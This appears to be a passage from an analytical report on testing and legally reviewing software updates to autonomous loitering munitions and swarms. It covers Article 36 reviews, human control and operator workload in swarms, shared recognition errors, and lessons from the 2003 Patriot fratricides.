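Flying 300 such missions one after another, at up to 320 seconds each, would take nearly 27 hours in the air, and 30,000 would take about 111 days. An army that wants an update the same day can reach these numbers only with recordings and simulations, unless it has many drones and test ranges. Scaleout claims that its software handles 30 images a second in flight, so ten seconds of video could supply 300 images. These would not be 300 independent trials, because they would show the same vehicle in the same light from nearly the same angle, and a model that recognises the first image will probably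 recognise the rest.

Frequent updates make it more likely that an unreliable version will pass by chance. A version with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing the 300 trials. If a company tests three such versions a day, it will test 21 in a week, and at least one will probably pass. Programmers who release only the version that passed may believe they have found a good one. They can guard against this mistake by retesting that version on scenes they have not used for any earlier version.

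### When old trials still count

Few armies could repeat every trial after every update, and they don't need to. If programmers have changed only the recognition model, earlier trials of the engine and the warhead remain valid. But testers should repeat trials of the command to stop an attack, even when nobody has changed that part of the software, because a larger model may use more of the computer's capacity and delay the response.

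Old results for recognition itself no longer count by themselves, because a different model produced them. The recordings from those trials are still useful, since testers can run both versions on them and compare the answers. Say the old version passed 300 trials without a failure, which puts its failure rate below about 1%. Testers then run both versions on 3,000 independent recorded scenes and get the same answer every time, so the versions disagree in fewer than about 0.1% of such scenes. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two disagree. Its failure rate is therefore below about 1.1%. (Each of the two limits holds with 95% confidence, so confidence in both together is at least 90%.)

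This comparison takes little work because nobody has to determine the right answer for each scene. It is valid only if the recordings show the same mixture of places, weather and objects as the trials did, and if the programmers have not used those recordings for training. Recordings also can't show everything that happens in flight, because if the new version turns left where the old one turned right, its camera will capture things that no one recorded.

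The comparison does not cover tanks with tyres, where the software's outputs are supposed to change. Testers need new trials for those tanks and for everything that resembles them, such as the silage heaps. When only a few hours are available, a sensible plan is to replay the old scenes to check everything that should have stayed the same and use the live flights to test what is new.

### What Article 36 requires

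Even an update that passes these tests may need a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains that sensors and software are part of the weapon system if they are critical to an attack. This clearly includes a recognition model that picks the target.

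More than 170 states are parties to the protocol. They include Russia and Ukraine, as the Lieber Institute post *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023) notes, so Article 36 binds both sides in the war with the fastest software updates. But fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out Article 36 reviews, according to a 2019 count that Buchan repeats. The Lieber Institute post names nine countries with formal procedures. They include Sweden, where BAE Systems is developing ALMA, but not Russia or Ukraine. According to a report that the post cites, Ukrainian units share their drone modifications in chat groups and use them with little oversight.

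A state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own legal review rather than rely on the seller's opinion or another state's review. The same rule should logically apply to updates that materially change the weapon, so if a manufacturer sent one such update to five countries, each would have to review it. Outsiders can rarely check whether these reviews took place, because states usually keep them secret.

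The United States is not a party to the protocol and does not accept that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, requires such reviews. It conducts them under a policy that McKee and Colclough say is older than the protocol, and has called them a best practice for implementing the law on weapons. Israel, also not a party, takes a similar position. Both countries might still have a duty to review weapons under the Geneva Conventions. All parties to the conventions promise to respect the law of armed conflict and ensure respect for it, and they can hardly do so without checking their weapons. Buchan accepts this argument but thinks the duty is narrower, applying before a weapon reaches the battlefield rather than from the time a state first studies it, and covering the law of armed conflict rather than all international law.

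American legal reviewers ask whether a weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. Retraining a model to recognise targets covered with tyres can hardly affect any answer except the second, and even that question is coarse. A weapon that wrongly attacks a civilian vehicle in three cases out of a hundred may well not be inherently indiscriminate, though a test engineer might refuse to release it. A legal review therefore can't replace the tests. For an update, it is useful mainly for the conditions that reviewers attach to the weapon's use.

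### Which updates need a new review

According to the Lieber Institute's 2023 post, US Army Regulation 27-53 invalidates an earlier review if the weapon is "no longer the same system or capability described in the legal review request". McKee and Colclough instead summarise the rule as a test of whether soldiers have substantially changed the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. They also cite a Pentagon directive that requires a review of all new or modified weapons, which, read literally, covers any update.

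Under the regulation's wording, whether a software change needs a new review depends largely on how the original request described the weapon. If the request described a munition that recognises armoured vehicles, a model that also recognises them when they are covered with tyres still fits the description. Every retraining goes beyond the request, however, if it described a particular version with a measured error rate. Officers who want few reviews therefore have a reason to write vague requests. The remedy is to state in the request which objects the weapon treats as targets, how often it may be wrong about them and in what surroundings.

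Proposals differ on which software changes should require a new legal review. The 2023 post would require a new national review if a change significantly alters a weapon's mission, purpose or performance, and Buchan would require one for any "material change". McKee and Colclough ask whether retraining on new enemy tactics should count, but don't answer. Four possible updates show how the tests differ.

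| Update | Changed purpose? | Changed performance? | Retraining on new enemy tactics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns to recognise tanks with tyres | No | Yes, but perhaps only for those tanks | Yes |
| The model looks for supply lorries as well as tanks | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model reports a tank on weaker evidence | No | Yes | No |
| The software saves power, so the munition can search for an hour longer | No | Yes, but reviewers may think it minor | No |

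Asking about purpose is simple and flags the lorry update, but it misses the looser setting, which raised the number of civilian vehicles picked out from 1 to 10 in the earlier example. Asking about retraining flags every response to an enemy trick, including harmless responses, but misses the other three updates.

Changed performance is the best of these tests, but someone has to decide how much change requires a new review. In the 2023 post's examples from older weapons, an artillery shell with a modestly longer range needs no new review, but a shell that scatters smaller munitions does. Buchan would not require a review if engineers made an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. That is reasonable for a drone that flies to a fixed point and back. But a munition that searches on its own could use the saved fuel to search for longer, so reviewers should at least check whether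 the limits on time and area still fit.

A better threshold for recognition software would depend on how the new version's behaviour differs from the old one's. If they differ only on tanks with tyres, a brief review near the front may be enough. If the new version also attacks objects that the old one left alone, the update should go to the national reviewers, whatever its developers meant to change. Each new version should be compared with the last one that had a full review. Otherwise, twenty updates that each change the answer in 0.5% of scenes could together change it in up to 10%, even though each looked minor.

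None of these thresholds works for a device that keeps learning on its own, because nobody decides when to change it. Buchan acknowledges that testing has limits when software keeps learning after release, but he argues that states need not review AI-enabled weapons continuously. Australia, by contrast, plans to extend reviews across an autonomous weapon's whole life. Buchan's position works for updates that people release one at a time, but if a munition learned in use, reviewers would have to follow the Australian plan or forbid the learning.

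### Who should carry out the review

Lawyers in the National Security Law Division at Army headquarters review most of the Army's weapons. McKee and Colclough call this a "single point of failure" that can't keep up with innovation at the front, and propose three remedies.

One proposal is to let legal advisers in the units carry out preliminary reviews, with final approval given higher up as the weapon matures. A brigade's lawyer could draft the review while soldiers are still experimenting with the weapon, and lower levels could receive more authority during combat operations. A second proposal is to delegate certain categories of review to a theatre headquarters. National lawyers might review a basic system once, and lawyers in the theatre would then check that each modification still complies with the law. The last proposal is to keep reviews at the national headquarters but set up a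 board to fast-track urgent cases, with AI to help sort them.

McKee and Colclough do not say how long reviews take now or how many are waiting. The Lieber Institute's 2023 post quotes W. Hays Parks, who reviewed weapons for the US Army from 1979 to 2003 and knew of no backlog or delay. His experience predates software that changes several times a day, so it doesn't refute their argument. But the Army should find out which steps take the most time before it moves the decision. If collecting pictures and testing take up most of the time, getting a faster decision from the lawyer will save little.

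Unit lawyers know the area and the enemy, and can talk to the crew. But they advise the commander who wants the update, which makes it harder for them to refuse it. Buchan is more worried that they may not know enough. Reviewers must understand how programmers trained the model and what the test results mean, and a legal adviser in the field may have no engineer to ask. He also doubts that such advisers could always apply the full range of international law. Parks held that reviews had to take place at national level.

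Most of the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential guide to the law on cyber operations, thought that advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command could replace a formal review. Michael Schmitt, one of the manual's editors, and Jeffrey Biller caution that the speed of such operations could be a serious obstacle to a meaningful review, even with lawyers on the planning team. A lawyer who has only twenty minutes to review a munition's retrained model faces the same obstacle.

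The 2023 post suggests that lawyers in the field decide only whether a modified weapon needs a new national review. This would work well if national experts have reviewed the basic system and specified in advance which changes the theatre may approve. For example, they could allow new pictures of tanks, but no new types of target and no increase in mistaken attacks on civilian vehicles. The lawyer in the theatre would then compare test results with written limits, which is more realistic in one evening than judging the model from scratch. Testers who answer to someone other than the commander should supply the results. Some updates will fall outside the limits, and the fast-track board would be useful for these.

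The 2023 post also points out that an army can require permission to use a modified weapon rather than permission to modify it. Programmers could then start adapting the software to the tyres as soon as they heard of them, while the lawyers prepared their questions.

Buchan wants reviewers to advise commanders on how to use a weapon lawfully, as well as approve or reject it. He describes this kind of review as a "dyadic process". In his example, tests show that an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun can tell combatants from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in suitable conditions.

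Such a checklist becomes outdated when the software changes. If version 8 can see through tyres but has not been tested enough in villages, its checklist should limit it to open country, even if version 7 had no such limit. Commanders also have to report back, because they will be the first to learn that the weapon has missed a tank or picked out a tractor. Buchan says little about such reports.

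The strongest objection to a slow review is that the old version may be dangerous too. If a drone ranks the objects it finds and can't recognise the tank, it will put something else at the top of its list. Until the tests and review are complete, the unit can have an operator confirm each target on the screen, rather than rely on the old model alone or use a new one that nobody has tested properly. The unit will be able to carry out fewer attacks this way, and none where the enemy jams the link between the operator and the munition.

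## How a swarm divides its targets and what its operator controls

An operator watching a single munition can confirm every target on a screen. A swarm may contain dozens of munitions, and its software assigns their targets in flight. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute UNIDIR, describes how the US Air Force ran into this problem when it began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from an aircraft. Planners wanted a flight plan for each drone, but the drones determined their own paths as they flew, so the planners had to get used to reserving a box of airspace for the whole swarm.

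Ekelhof and Persi Paoli think that directing each machine in a swarm individually is impossible and would defeat the purpose, so people have to control the swarm as a whole. In their view, this doesn't have to end human control. How much control remains depends heavily on how orders pass between machines.

### Central, leader-based and distributed coordination

In the simplest arrangement, one munition acts as the controller. It receives the operator's orders, keeps a list of which munition has which target, and sends each one its task. An operator who can reach the controller can see the whole list and cancel a target with one order. If the enemy shoots down the controller, another munition has to replace it, for example the one with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest. The replacement needs a current copy of the list. If the operator cancels a target and the controller crashes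 before passing on the cancellation, the target will still be on the new controller's list.

With leader-based coordination, the operator sends orders to several leaders, each of which directs a squad of munitions. The swarm can survive the loss of a leader, but an order to stop must pass through the leaders to reach the other munitions, which adds a delay that grows with the size of the swarm. The operator sees what the leaders report. An order may reach one leader and not another, so that one squad breaks off its attack while another continues.

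In distributed coordination, the operator broadcasts an order to the whole swarm, and the software on each munition works out that munition's part without a controller, often through a kind of auction. When one munition detects a target, each munition calculates a score from factors such as its distance, fuel and warhead. They exchange scores, and the munition with the best score takes the target. If the enemy shoots that munition down, the others repeat the auction. This makes the swarm hard to disrupt, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that people may not be able to predict its specific actions. The operator may see which munition won an auction, but will find it hard to work out why.

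An auction also makes it easy for an operator to give the wrong stop order. Suppose munition 4 is about to attack a lorry and the operator sees a child beside it. If the operator orders only munition 4 to break off, munition 7 may attack the lorry instead. To protect the child, the operator has to cancel the lorry as a target for the whole swarm. With a single munition the two orders have the same effect, so someone trained on a Switchblade might overlook the difference. A safer design would cancel the target for the whole swarm by default whenever an operator presses "stop".

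Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare these arrangements on qualities such as resilience, speed and predictability, and find that none is best on every quality. Central coordination is more predictable, while distributed coordination copes better with losses. They suggest that resilience and speed may matter most in an attack meant to overwhelm air defences, and predictability in an attack on poorly protected targets. Their rankings are relative judgements, not measurements. Real swarms may also mix the methods, for instance by voting to agree on shared data while following a leader's route. An operator who knows only that a swarm is "distributed" doesn't know how much of the swarm an order to stop will reach.

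The operator also does not watch the swarm directly. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), which is mainly about disaster response, points out that software has already filtered, combined and ranked whatever appears on the operator's screen. A symbol marked "tank" is the recognition model's classification. If it is wrong, the screen may show nothing that would give the operator a reason to stop the attack.

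### When a swarm splits in two

Suppose ten munitions share a list of five targets, and their commander has allowed five attacks. At 12:00, a jammer splits the swarm, leaving six munitions in contact with the operator and four cut off. At 12:01, the operator learns that one of the targets is a field hospital and cancels it. The six delete it from their list, but the four still have it. If the operator also moves a rocket launcher to the top of the list, only the six will give it priority. The operator's screen may show the hospital as cancelled even though only six munitions have removed it.

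Each group may also treat the munitions it no longer receives signals from as lost and take over their targets. The six could then attack the four targets left on their list, and the other four munitions could attack four of the five targets on the old list. That would make eight attacks instead of the five the commander allowed. Some targets would be hit by two warheads, although the estimate of civilian harm was based on one.

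Better software can't remove this problem completely, because a munition that loses contact with another can't determine whether the other has crashed or is behind a hill. It must either wait or act on information that may be out of date. Designers could require more than half of the original swarm to agree before any attack. The group of four would then have to wait, which would prevent the double attacks. But if the operator's link had been to the group of four, the group of six would still have had a majority and could have attacked the hospital without receiving the update that took it off the target list.

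Permission to attack should therefore expire. If each munition needs a fresh signal from the operator every minute, a group that loses contact can follow an outdated order for at most a minute. As with the cautious link-loss rules, however, an enemy can stop the attack by jamming. The limit on the number of attacks is easier to protect. Planners can divide it before launch by giving only five of the ten munitions permission to attack, although the swarm then loses an attack whenever the enemy shoots down one of those five.

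The danger continues after the links return. If the six munitions have deleted the hospital from their list, the four may send it back to them as a target that seems to be missing. The swarm has to keep a record of every cancellation, and each cancellation should override any munition's report until a person lifts the cancellation.

### How many requests one person can check

If ten munitions each send an approval request every five minutes, their operator receives two requests a minute. At 20 seconds per check, the operator spends 40 seconds of every minute on checks, or 67% of the time. Thirty munitions would send six requests a minute, which would take two minutes to check. The operator could therefore check at most half of them, and the rest would go unanswered or be approved without a proper check. Answering all six would leave ten seconds for each.

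One person could in theory manage fifteen munitions, but the practical limit is lower because requests arrive at irregular intervals. If they arrive at random, a request from a swarm of ten waits an average of 20 seconds before the operator can start on it. With fourteen munitions, the average wait is 140 seconds, in which a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers almost two kilometres. Attackers also often time a swarm's munitions to arrive together and overwhelm a defence. If ten munitions reach the area at once and all request approval, the last one waits three minutes.

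Designers can reduce the operator's workload by letting the operator command the group instead of its members. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of research on how people and swarms work together, reports that manual control causes the highest workload, whereas with group commands the workload can stay about constant as the swarm grows. This helps when a swarm searches a forest for a missing hiker. In an attack, however, the workload may stay constant only because the operator no longer looks at each target; someone who approves thirty attacks together in 20 seconds has an average of two-thirds of a second to consider each one.

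The number of munitions on the operator's screen can also change suddenly, for example when two halves of a swarm reconnect. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how people cope with such changes. They showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and the volunteers had to name its colour and rate their mental workload. Accuracy hardly changed when the next clip had two drones more or fewer. Compared with when the number stayed the same, the volunteers did worse after an increase of eight or more and slightly better after a decrease of that size. After small decreases, they tended to rate their workload higher than they otherwise would have for that number of drones, as though some of the earlier effort remained.

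The result suggests that an operator may lose track of a swarm just after it reconnects, when there is most to sort out. But spotting a missing colour is very different from judging a target, and the two experiments were small, with 16 and 18 people. Hunt and colleagues also note that the number of robots one person can manage depends on the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

### One commander and a hundred robots

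*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers with an emphatic yes. Checking each of a hundred machines for 20 seconds every five minutes would take up 667% of one person's time. The people in the study could manage because their job was not to check each machine in this way.

Adams and colleagues studied the last field exercise of OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Small drones and ground robots searched a mock town in which printed tags stood for civilians, enemies, explosives and clues. Robots and some of the "enemies" could disable each other over Bluetooth. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and mostly gave orders such as to search the outside of a building. Software could then pick suitable robots, which planned their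 own routes. When a robot read a tag, software looked up its meaning and triggered the robot's response.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm used the readings to estimate workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) counted as overload. Adams and colleagues give 3.19% because they divide the number of overload estimates by the number of normal ones. The share rose to 16.2% during 35 minutes on 16 November, when visitors were watching and the team was trying to keep as many vehicles as possible in action.

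The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It happened the next day, with only about 30 vehicles, all simulated, as the commander kept trying to issue orders while the team struggled with a failing radio network. On another occasion, data on the robots' positions arrived at least half a minute late. The commander kept sending out robots anyway and said afterwards, "We were flying blind." Both commanders also found it tiring to pick vehicles one by one when they couldn't rely on the software to do it. The hardest moments therefore came when the automation failed, and an enemy would try to cause such failures in a war.

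Both "one person" and "100 robots" need explanation. Only two people served as commanders, and both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. On the visitors' day, a single commander sent out 103 different vehicles over two hours, some of them simulated. The largest deployment, with 110 vehicles, had two commanders. Other people changed batteries, looked after safety and ran the computer that relayed the orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by the programme's other team, lists five human roles. That team's commander planned the mission but did not directly command the swarm.

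Adams and colleagues also couldn't measure visual workload directly, though the job relied heavily on sight. The commanders couldn't wear an eye tracker with the headset, so the visual part of the workload figures came from a model made for a different task.

The exercise is good evidence that a trained person can launch and redirect a large group of robots while software handles the details, but it is little evidence of how well that person would supervise attacks. DARPA chose tags that robots could recognise easily, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that made more recognition errors might raise the workload. The commander had no useful live video outdoors, so could not have checked whether a civilian was standing beside a target. The study also did not count how often a commander made the wrong decision. Low workload is not evidence of good control, because an operator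 who approves every request without reading it also has a very low workload. Adams, talking about delivery drones in Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*, calls the work a first step and not "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

### When every munition makes the same mistake

An operator who can't check every target could have the munitions check each other, but this may prevent few mistakes if they all use the same recognition model. Suppose the model mistakes one civilian lorry in a hundred for a rocket launcher, and the swarm attacks only if three munitions agree. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong about one lorry in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if one munition mistakes the pipes on a lorry's roof for rockets, the others probably will too, so the rate could stay close to one in a hundred.

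Looking from different angles helps somewhat. Suppose the second munition repeats the first one's mistake half the time, and the third repeats it in 80% of those cases. All three would then be wrong about one lorry in 250 (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8), which is 4,000 times the rate in the first calculation. Multiplying makers' hit rates leads to the same error. The problem is even worse if the second and third munitions rely on the first one's report, because the swarm then counts one camera's mistake three times.

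Shared mistakes are also harder to find in tests. If each munition in a swarm of twenty has a 1% chance of attacking a civilian object during a mission, the swarm will make an average of one such attack every five missions, whether or not the munitions share their mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, about 18% of missions will include at least one wrong attack. If they always make the same mistake, 99% of missions will include no wrong attacks and 1% will include twenty. Over 50 test missions, testers would almost certainly discover the problem in the first case, but they would have a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong in the second.

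Testers should therefore show several munitions the same scene and count how often they fail together. A second type of sensor or a model trained on different pictures makes shared mistakes less likely. So does having a person look at the lorry, provided the on-screen label "rocket launcher" hasn't already influenced their judgement.

### Golden Horde's list of plays

A single fault can spoil a whole group's attack even when its software has identified the right targets. This happened on 15 December 2020 in the first flight test of Golden Horde, a US Air Force programme on bombs that work together. An F-16 fighter released two modified Small Diameter Bombs, which made contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2021). The jammer was not the most important target under the rules of engagement that a mission planner had loaded into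 the bombs before the flight. The bombs' software then identified the two targets with the highest priority.

The bombs hit neither of them. Because of what AFRL calls "an improper weapon software load", the new guidance commands never reached the navigation system, and the bombs struck a "failsafe target location". AFRL does not say where this was or who chose it. A bomb can't return after release, so it needs a place to fall if the strike cannot go as planned. In a war, somebody would have to check that place for civilians as carefully as the target itself.

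Anyone following the messages between the two bombs would have expected them to strike the priority targets. An operator who sees the swarm's plan on a display therefore can't be sure that the weapons are following it. An order to stop could fail in the same way if the communication software accepted it but the navigation system never received it.

The bombs could act only according to an approved list of "plays", AFRL's term for fixed behaviours that a group of weapons turns on or off when preset conditions occur. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call a similar arrangement "behavioural control" and compare it to the standing procedures that soldiers follow. Such control makes a swarm more predictable, but it is of little use in a situation for which nobody has written a play.

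AFRL calls the bombs semi-autonomous because of this list of plays and the rules of engagement. The list limits how the bombs may attack, but that does not mean a person chose what they attack. In its statement, AFRL does not say whether the planner picked out each possible target beforehand. If so, the bombs only chose among targets that a person had selected, and the label is right. But if the planner supplied types of target and an order of priority, and the bombs found the targets themselves, they fit the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

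The second test used four bombs and took place on 19 February 2021, just over nine weeks after the first. AFRL reports that engineers had fixed the software and checked it in simulations that included real hardware. This time the bombs identified a target that appeared during the test, divided several targets among themselves and coordinated the timing of their strikes. AFRL says the technology lets weapons respond to changes "without real-time human intervention".

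In the final test, on 25 May 2021, two F-16s released six bombs over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. A ground station sent the swarm an order to attack a new high-priority target (AFRL, 2021). Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight* adds that this was the programme's first target update in flight and that the bombs reached their targets. The programme showed that people could give a swarm a new target after launch, but none of these accounts mentions an order to cancel an attack. AFRL had no plans to use the technology on this bomb. It cancelled planned flights with decoys and moved the work to a simulation centre called the Colosseum.

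### Coordinated flight and the choice of targets

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote in 2020 that swarms were not yet operational. Small swarms now fly in combat in Ukraine, but systems called "swarms" divide work between people and software in very different ways.

| System | What the software does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Auterion's demonstration in Maryland | Flies five drones over the last 200 metres | The target, and the five points to hit on it |
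| Swarmer's software, as Fink and Westlake describe it | Helps determine which drone continues the mission | The target and whether to attack it |
| Swarmer's software, as Militarnyi describes it | Shares out reconnaissance and strike roles and coordinates parts of the attack | The mission and the target area |
| Golden Horde's bombs | Ranks targets under preset rules and assigns bombs to them | The rules and the list of plays, and in the last test a new target |
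| The robots in the OFFSET exercise | Picks robots, plans routes and responds to tags | The mission plan and the orders to groups |

Auterion's drones only coordinated their flight, so the most important decision stayed with the operator. Swarmer's software is harder to classify because the two descriptions of it differ. To classify it, outsiders would need to know how many of its combat missions involved several drones exchanging tasks, and in how many of those a person confirmed the target.

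American plans raise the same question. Swarm Forge, a project the Pentagon announced in January 2026, is meant to bring combat units and technology companies together to try out new ways of fighting with AI. Another plan would put Hivemind, the American company Shield AI's software for flying aircraft without a pilot, on LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone that resembles the Shahed. The software could simply coordinate flight, by keeping a group of LUCAS drones together on the way to coordinates that planners have chosen and finding a new route if the enemy jams GPS. It could also divide targets among the drones or search for new ones. Readers can't tell which of these it will do from the word "swarm" or the product's name.

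One way to tell whether people or software choose a drone's target is to look at what the drone does if its original target has gone by the time it arrives. If it flies to another target that a person has already approved, or comes down in a place that planners have checked, people are still choosing what it hits. If it searches for something else that fits its target profile, the software is choosing. A drone built for a one-way flight can't bring its warhead home, so its planners have to decide before launch what it will do if the target has gone.

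## How these weapons behave outside their design conditions

A drone that looks for another target when its first one has gone relies on its recognition model to tell a rocket launcher from a lorry. Testers have measured how well the model does this in particular places and weather, with a particular camera. A weapon can leave these design conditions when winter comes, when the enemy repaints its vehicles, or when its own operator sends it to the next valley.

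### Why a good test score may not hold elsewhere

Developers commonly split one collection of images at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other, as Colijn and Podar explain in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The test images are new to the model, but if a drone took the whole collection over dry farmland in July, a test score of 95% applies only to those conditions.

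A model that mistakes heaps of tyres for tanks relies on something that merely appeared alongside tanks in its training images. It can also come to rely on the ruts that heavy vehicles leave in dry soil. The ruts appear in the test images too, so nobody notices the problem until snow covers them. Colijn and Podar call this mismatch between training images and battlefield conditions data drift, and point out that it grows as a war goes on and the surroundings change. New uniforms can cause the same problem for a model that recognises soldiers.

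The clues can also correspond too loosely to what the commander cares about. Colijn and Podar imagine a system that is told to reduce the sound of gunfire and then attacks fireworks and construction sites. A more ordinary case would be a model that recognises tanks mainly by their tracks and mistakes an excavator for one.

A thermal camera picks out a vehicle by the difference between its temperature and the ground's, and at some times of day that difference almost disappears. The image also loses detail with distance. A lorry that covers 40 by 20 pixels at 500 metres covers only 20 by 10 at one kilometre, a quarter as many pixels. If ground fire forces a munition to search from further away than it did in the tests, the test results no longer describe its performance.

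Interference can cause a munition to attack the wrong target even when its recognition works perfectly. If jamming throws off its satellite navigation by two kilometres, it may search a town that its commander deliberately left out of the search area and attack lorries there.

Unlike the weather, enemy soldiers who know how a weapon identifies targets have a reason to make its test results unreliable. If a weapon missed 5% of tanks parked in the open during tests, that rate is a poor guide to how often it will miss tanks whose crews are hiding them. Decoys mostly waste munitions, but disguising military vehicles as civilian ones puts civilians in more danger. Programmers may respond by lowering the amount of evidence required to identify a target, and the weapon will then also target real civilian vehicles like those being imitated.

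### The same recogniser in two places

With one message, an operator can redirect a munition from the front to a market town, where the terrain, the traffic and the number of civilians nearby are different. Because the software stays the same, rules about retesting after updates do not apply.

A recogniser can become much less trustworthy in the town even if it works exactly as well there. For example, one that detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones might search 1,000 vehicles in each place.

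| | Near the front | Around the town |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 200 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles | 800 | 980 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 190 | 19 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 16 | about 20 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 92% | about 49% |

The munitions flag nearly the same number of civilian vehicles in both places. The share of correct alarms falls around the town because there are so few military vehicles there. If ten munitions each attack the first vehicle they flag, they will hit an average of 0.8 civilian vehicles near the front and about five around the town.

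To make an alarm in the town as reliable as one at the front, developers would have to cut the share of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged from 2% to about 0.16% without missing more military vehicles. But the recogniser would probably perform worse in an unfamiliar place. If it detected 80% of military vehicles there and wrongly flagged 5% of civilian ones, only about a quarter of its alarms would be right.

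An operator who checks each target can catch some of these mistakes. But an operator who learned to trust the alarm at the front, where it was right more than nine times out of ten, may keep trusting it in an area where it is right only about half the time. Before redirecting a munition, the operator therefore needs a rough estimate of how much of the traffic in the new area is military, which the manufacturer's tests can't provide.

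### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American crews ran into the same problem with Patriot, a ground-based system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. They mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, and several official inquiries followed.

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun descending to a base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing both airmen. This account is from the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal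 Air Force's inquiry.

Patriot's software classified objects by their flight profile and other features, including a missing IFF reply. Programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide. This made the criteria very broad, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

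The crew could check very little. Their equipment for the encrypted form of IFF was working, but the Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not show up in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an unencrypted form, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace picture. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, although people still made the decision to fire.

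The board listed eight contributory factors: the criteria, the missing links, the IFF failures on both sides, the rules of engagement, the missile crew's training, the planning of aircraft routes and misleading instructions to aircrew. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The American investigation placed more of the blame on the aircraft. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF and found that the missile crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

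These explanations lead to different remedies. The British explanation is more useful to weapon designers. A working IFF would have saved this Tornado, but the next aircraft with a hidden fault would have been in the same danger as long as the criteria stayed so broad.

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, an American Navy pilot, near Karbala. According to Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook White's F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which labelled its path a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. Each report made the other operators more confident without adding much evidence, as happens when errors are shared across a swarm. The command centre ordered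 two missiles fired. Central Command did not explain why the operators had mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile.

### How rare mistakes became a large share of the targets

Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Over 30 days, crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, at least eight of them successfully. In the same period, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

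Two wrongful shootings in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 0.005% per flight. Yet if the nine missiles and two aircraft were everything Patriot crews fired at, nearly one target in five was friendly. The board noted that up to about 60 Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could kill somebody.

It also called Patriot's software, displays and operating rules a "poor match" to the war. The Army had trained crews to trust a largely automatic system, as they would need to under a heavy missile attack, but in this war they faced a few missiles among thousands of friendly flights. Encrypted IFF also performed very poorly. The same weakness had appeared in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

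### What carries over to munitions

Patriot crews thought a missile was about to hit them or the troops they were protecting. A crew using a loitering munition against a parked lorry is rarely in that position and has less reason to hurry. Patriot also classified radar tracks, so its error rates can't be used to estimate how often a camera-based system will misidentify a tractor as a tank.

Broad criteria are a problem for munitions too. Designers who fear missing a target will write a wide target profile, and the resulting mistakes may appear only in crowded airspace or on busy roads. The British board's remedy, a profile fitted to the enemy actually present, would also work for munitions if someone revises the profile when the munition is used elsewhere.

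The Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited. The board thought the system would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A loitering munition can wait far more easily than that crew could, and its designers could make it observe a vehicle again from another direction before attacking.

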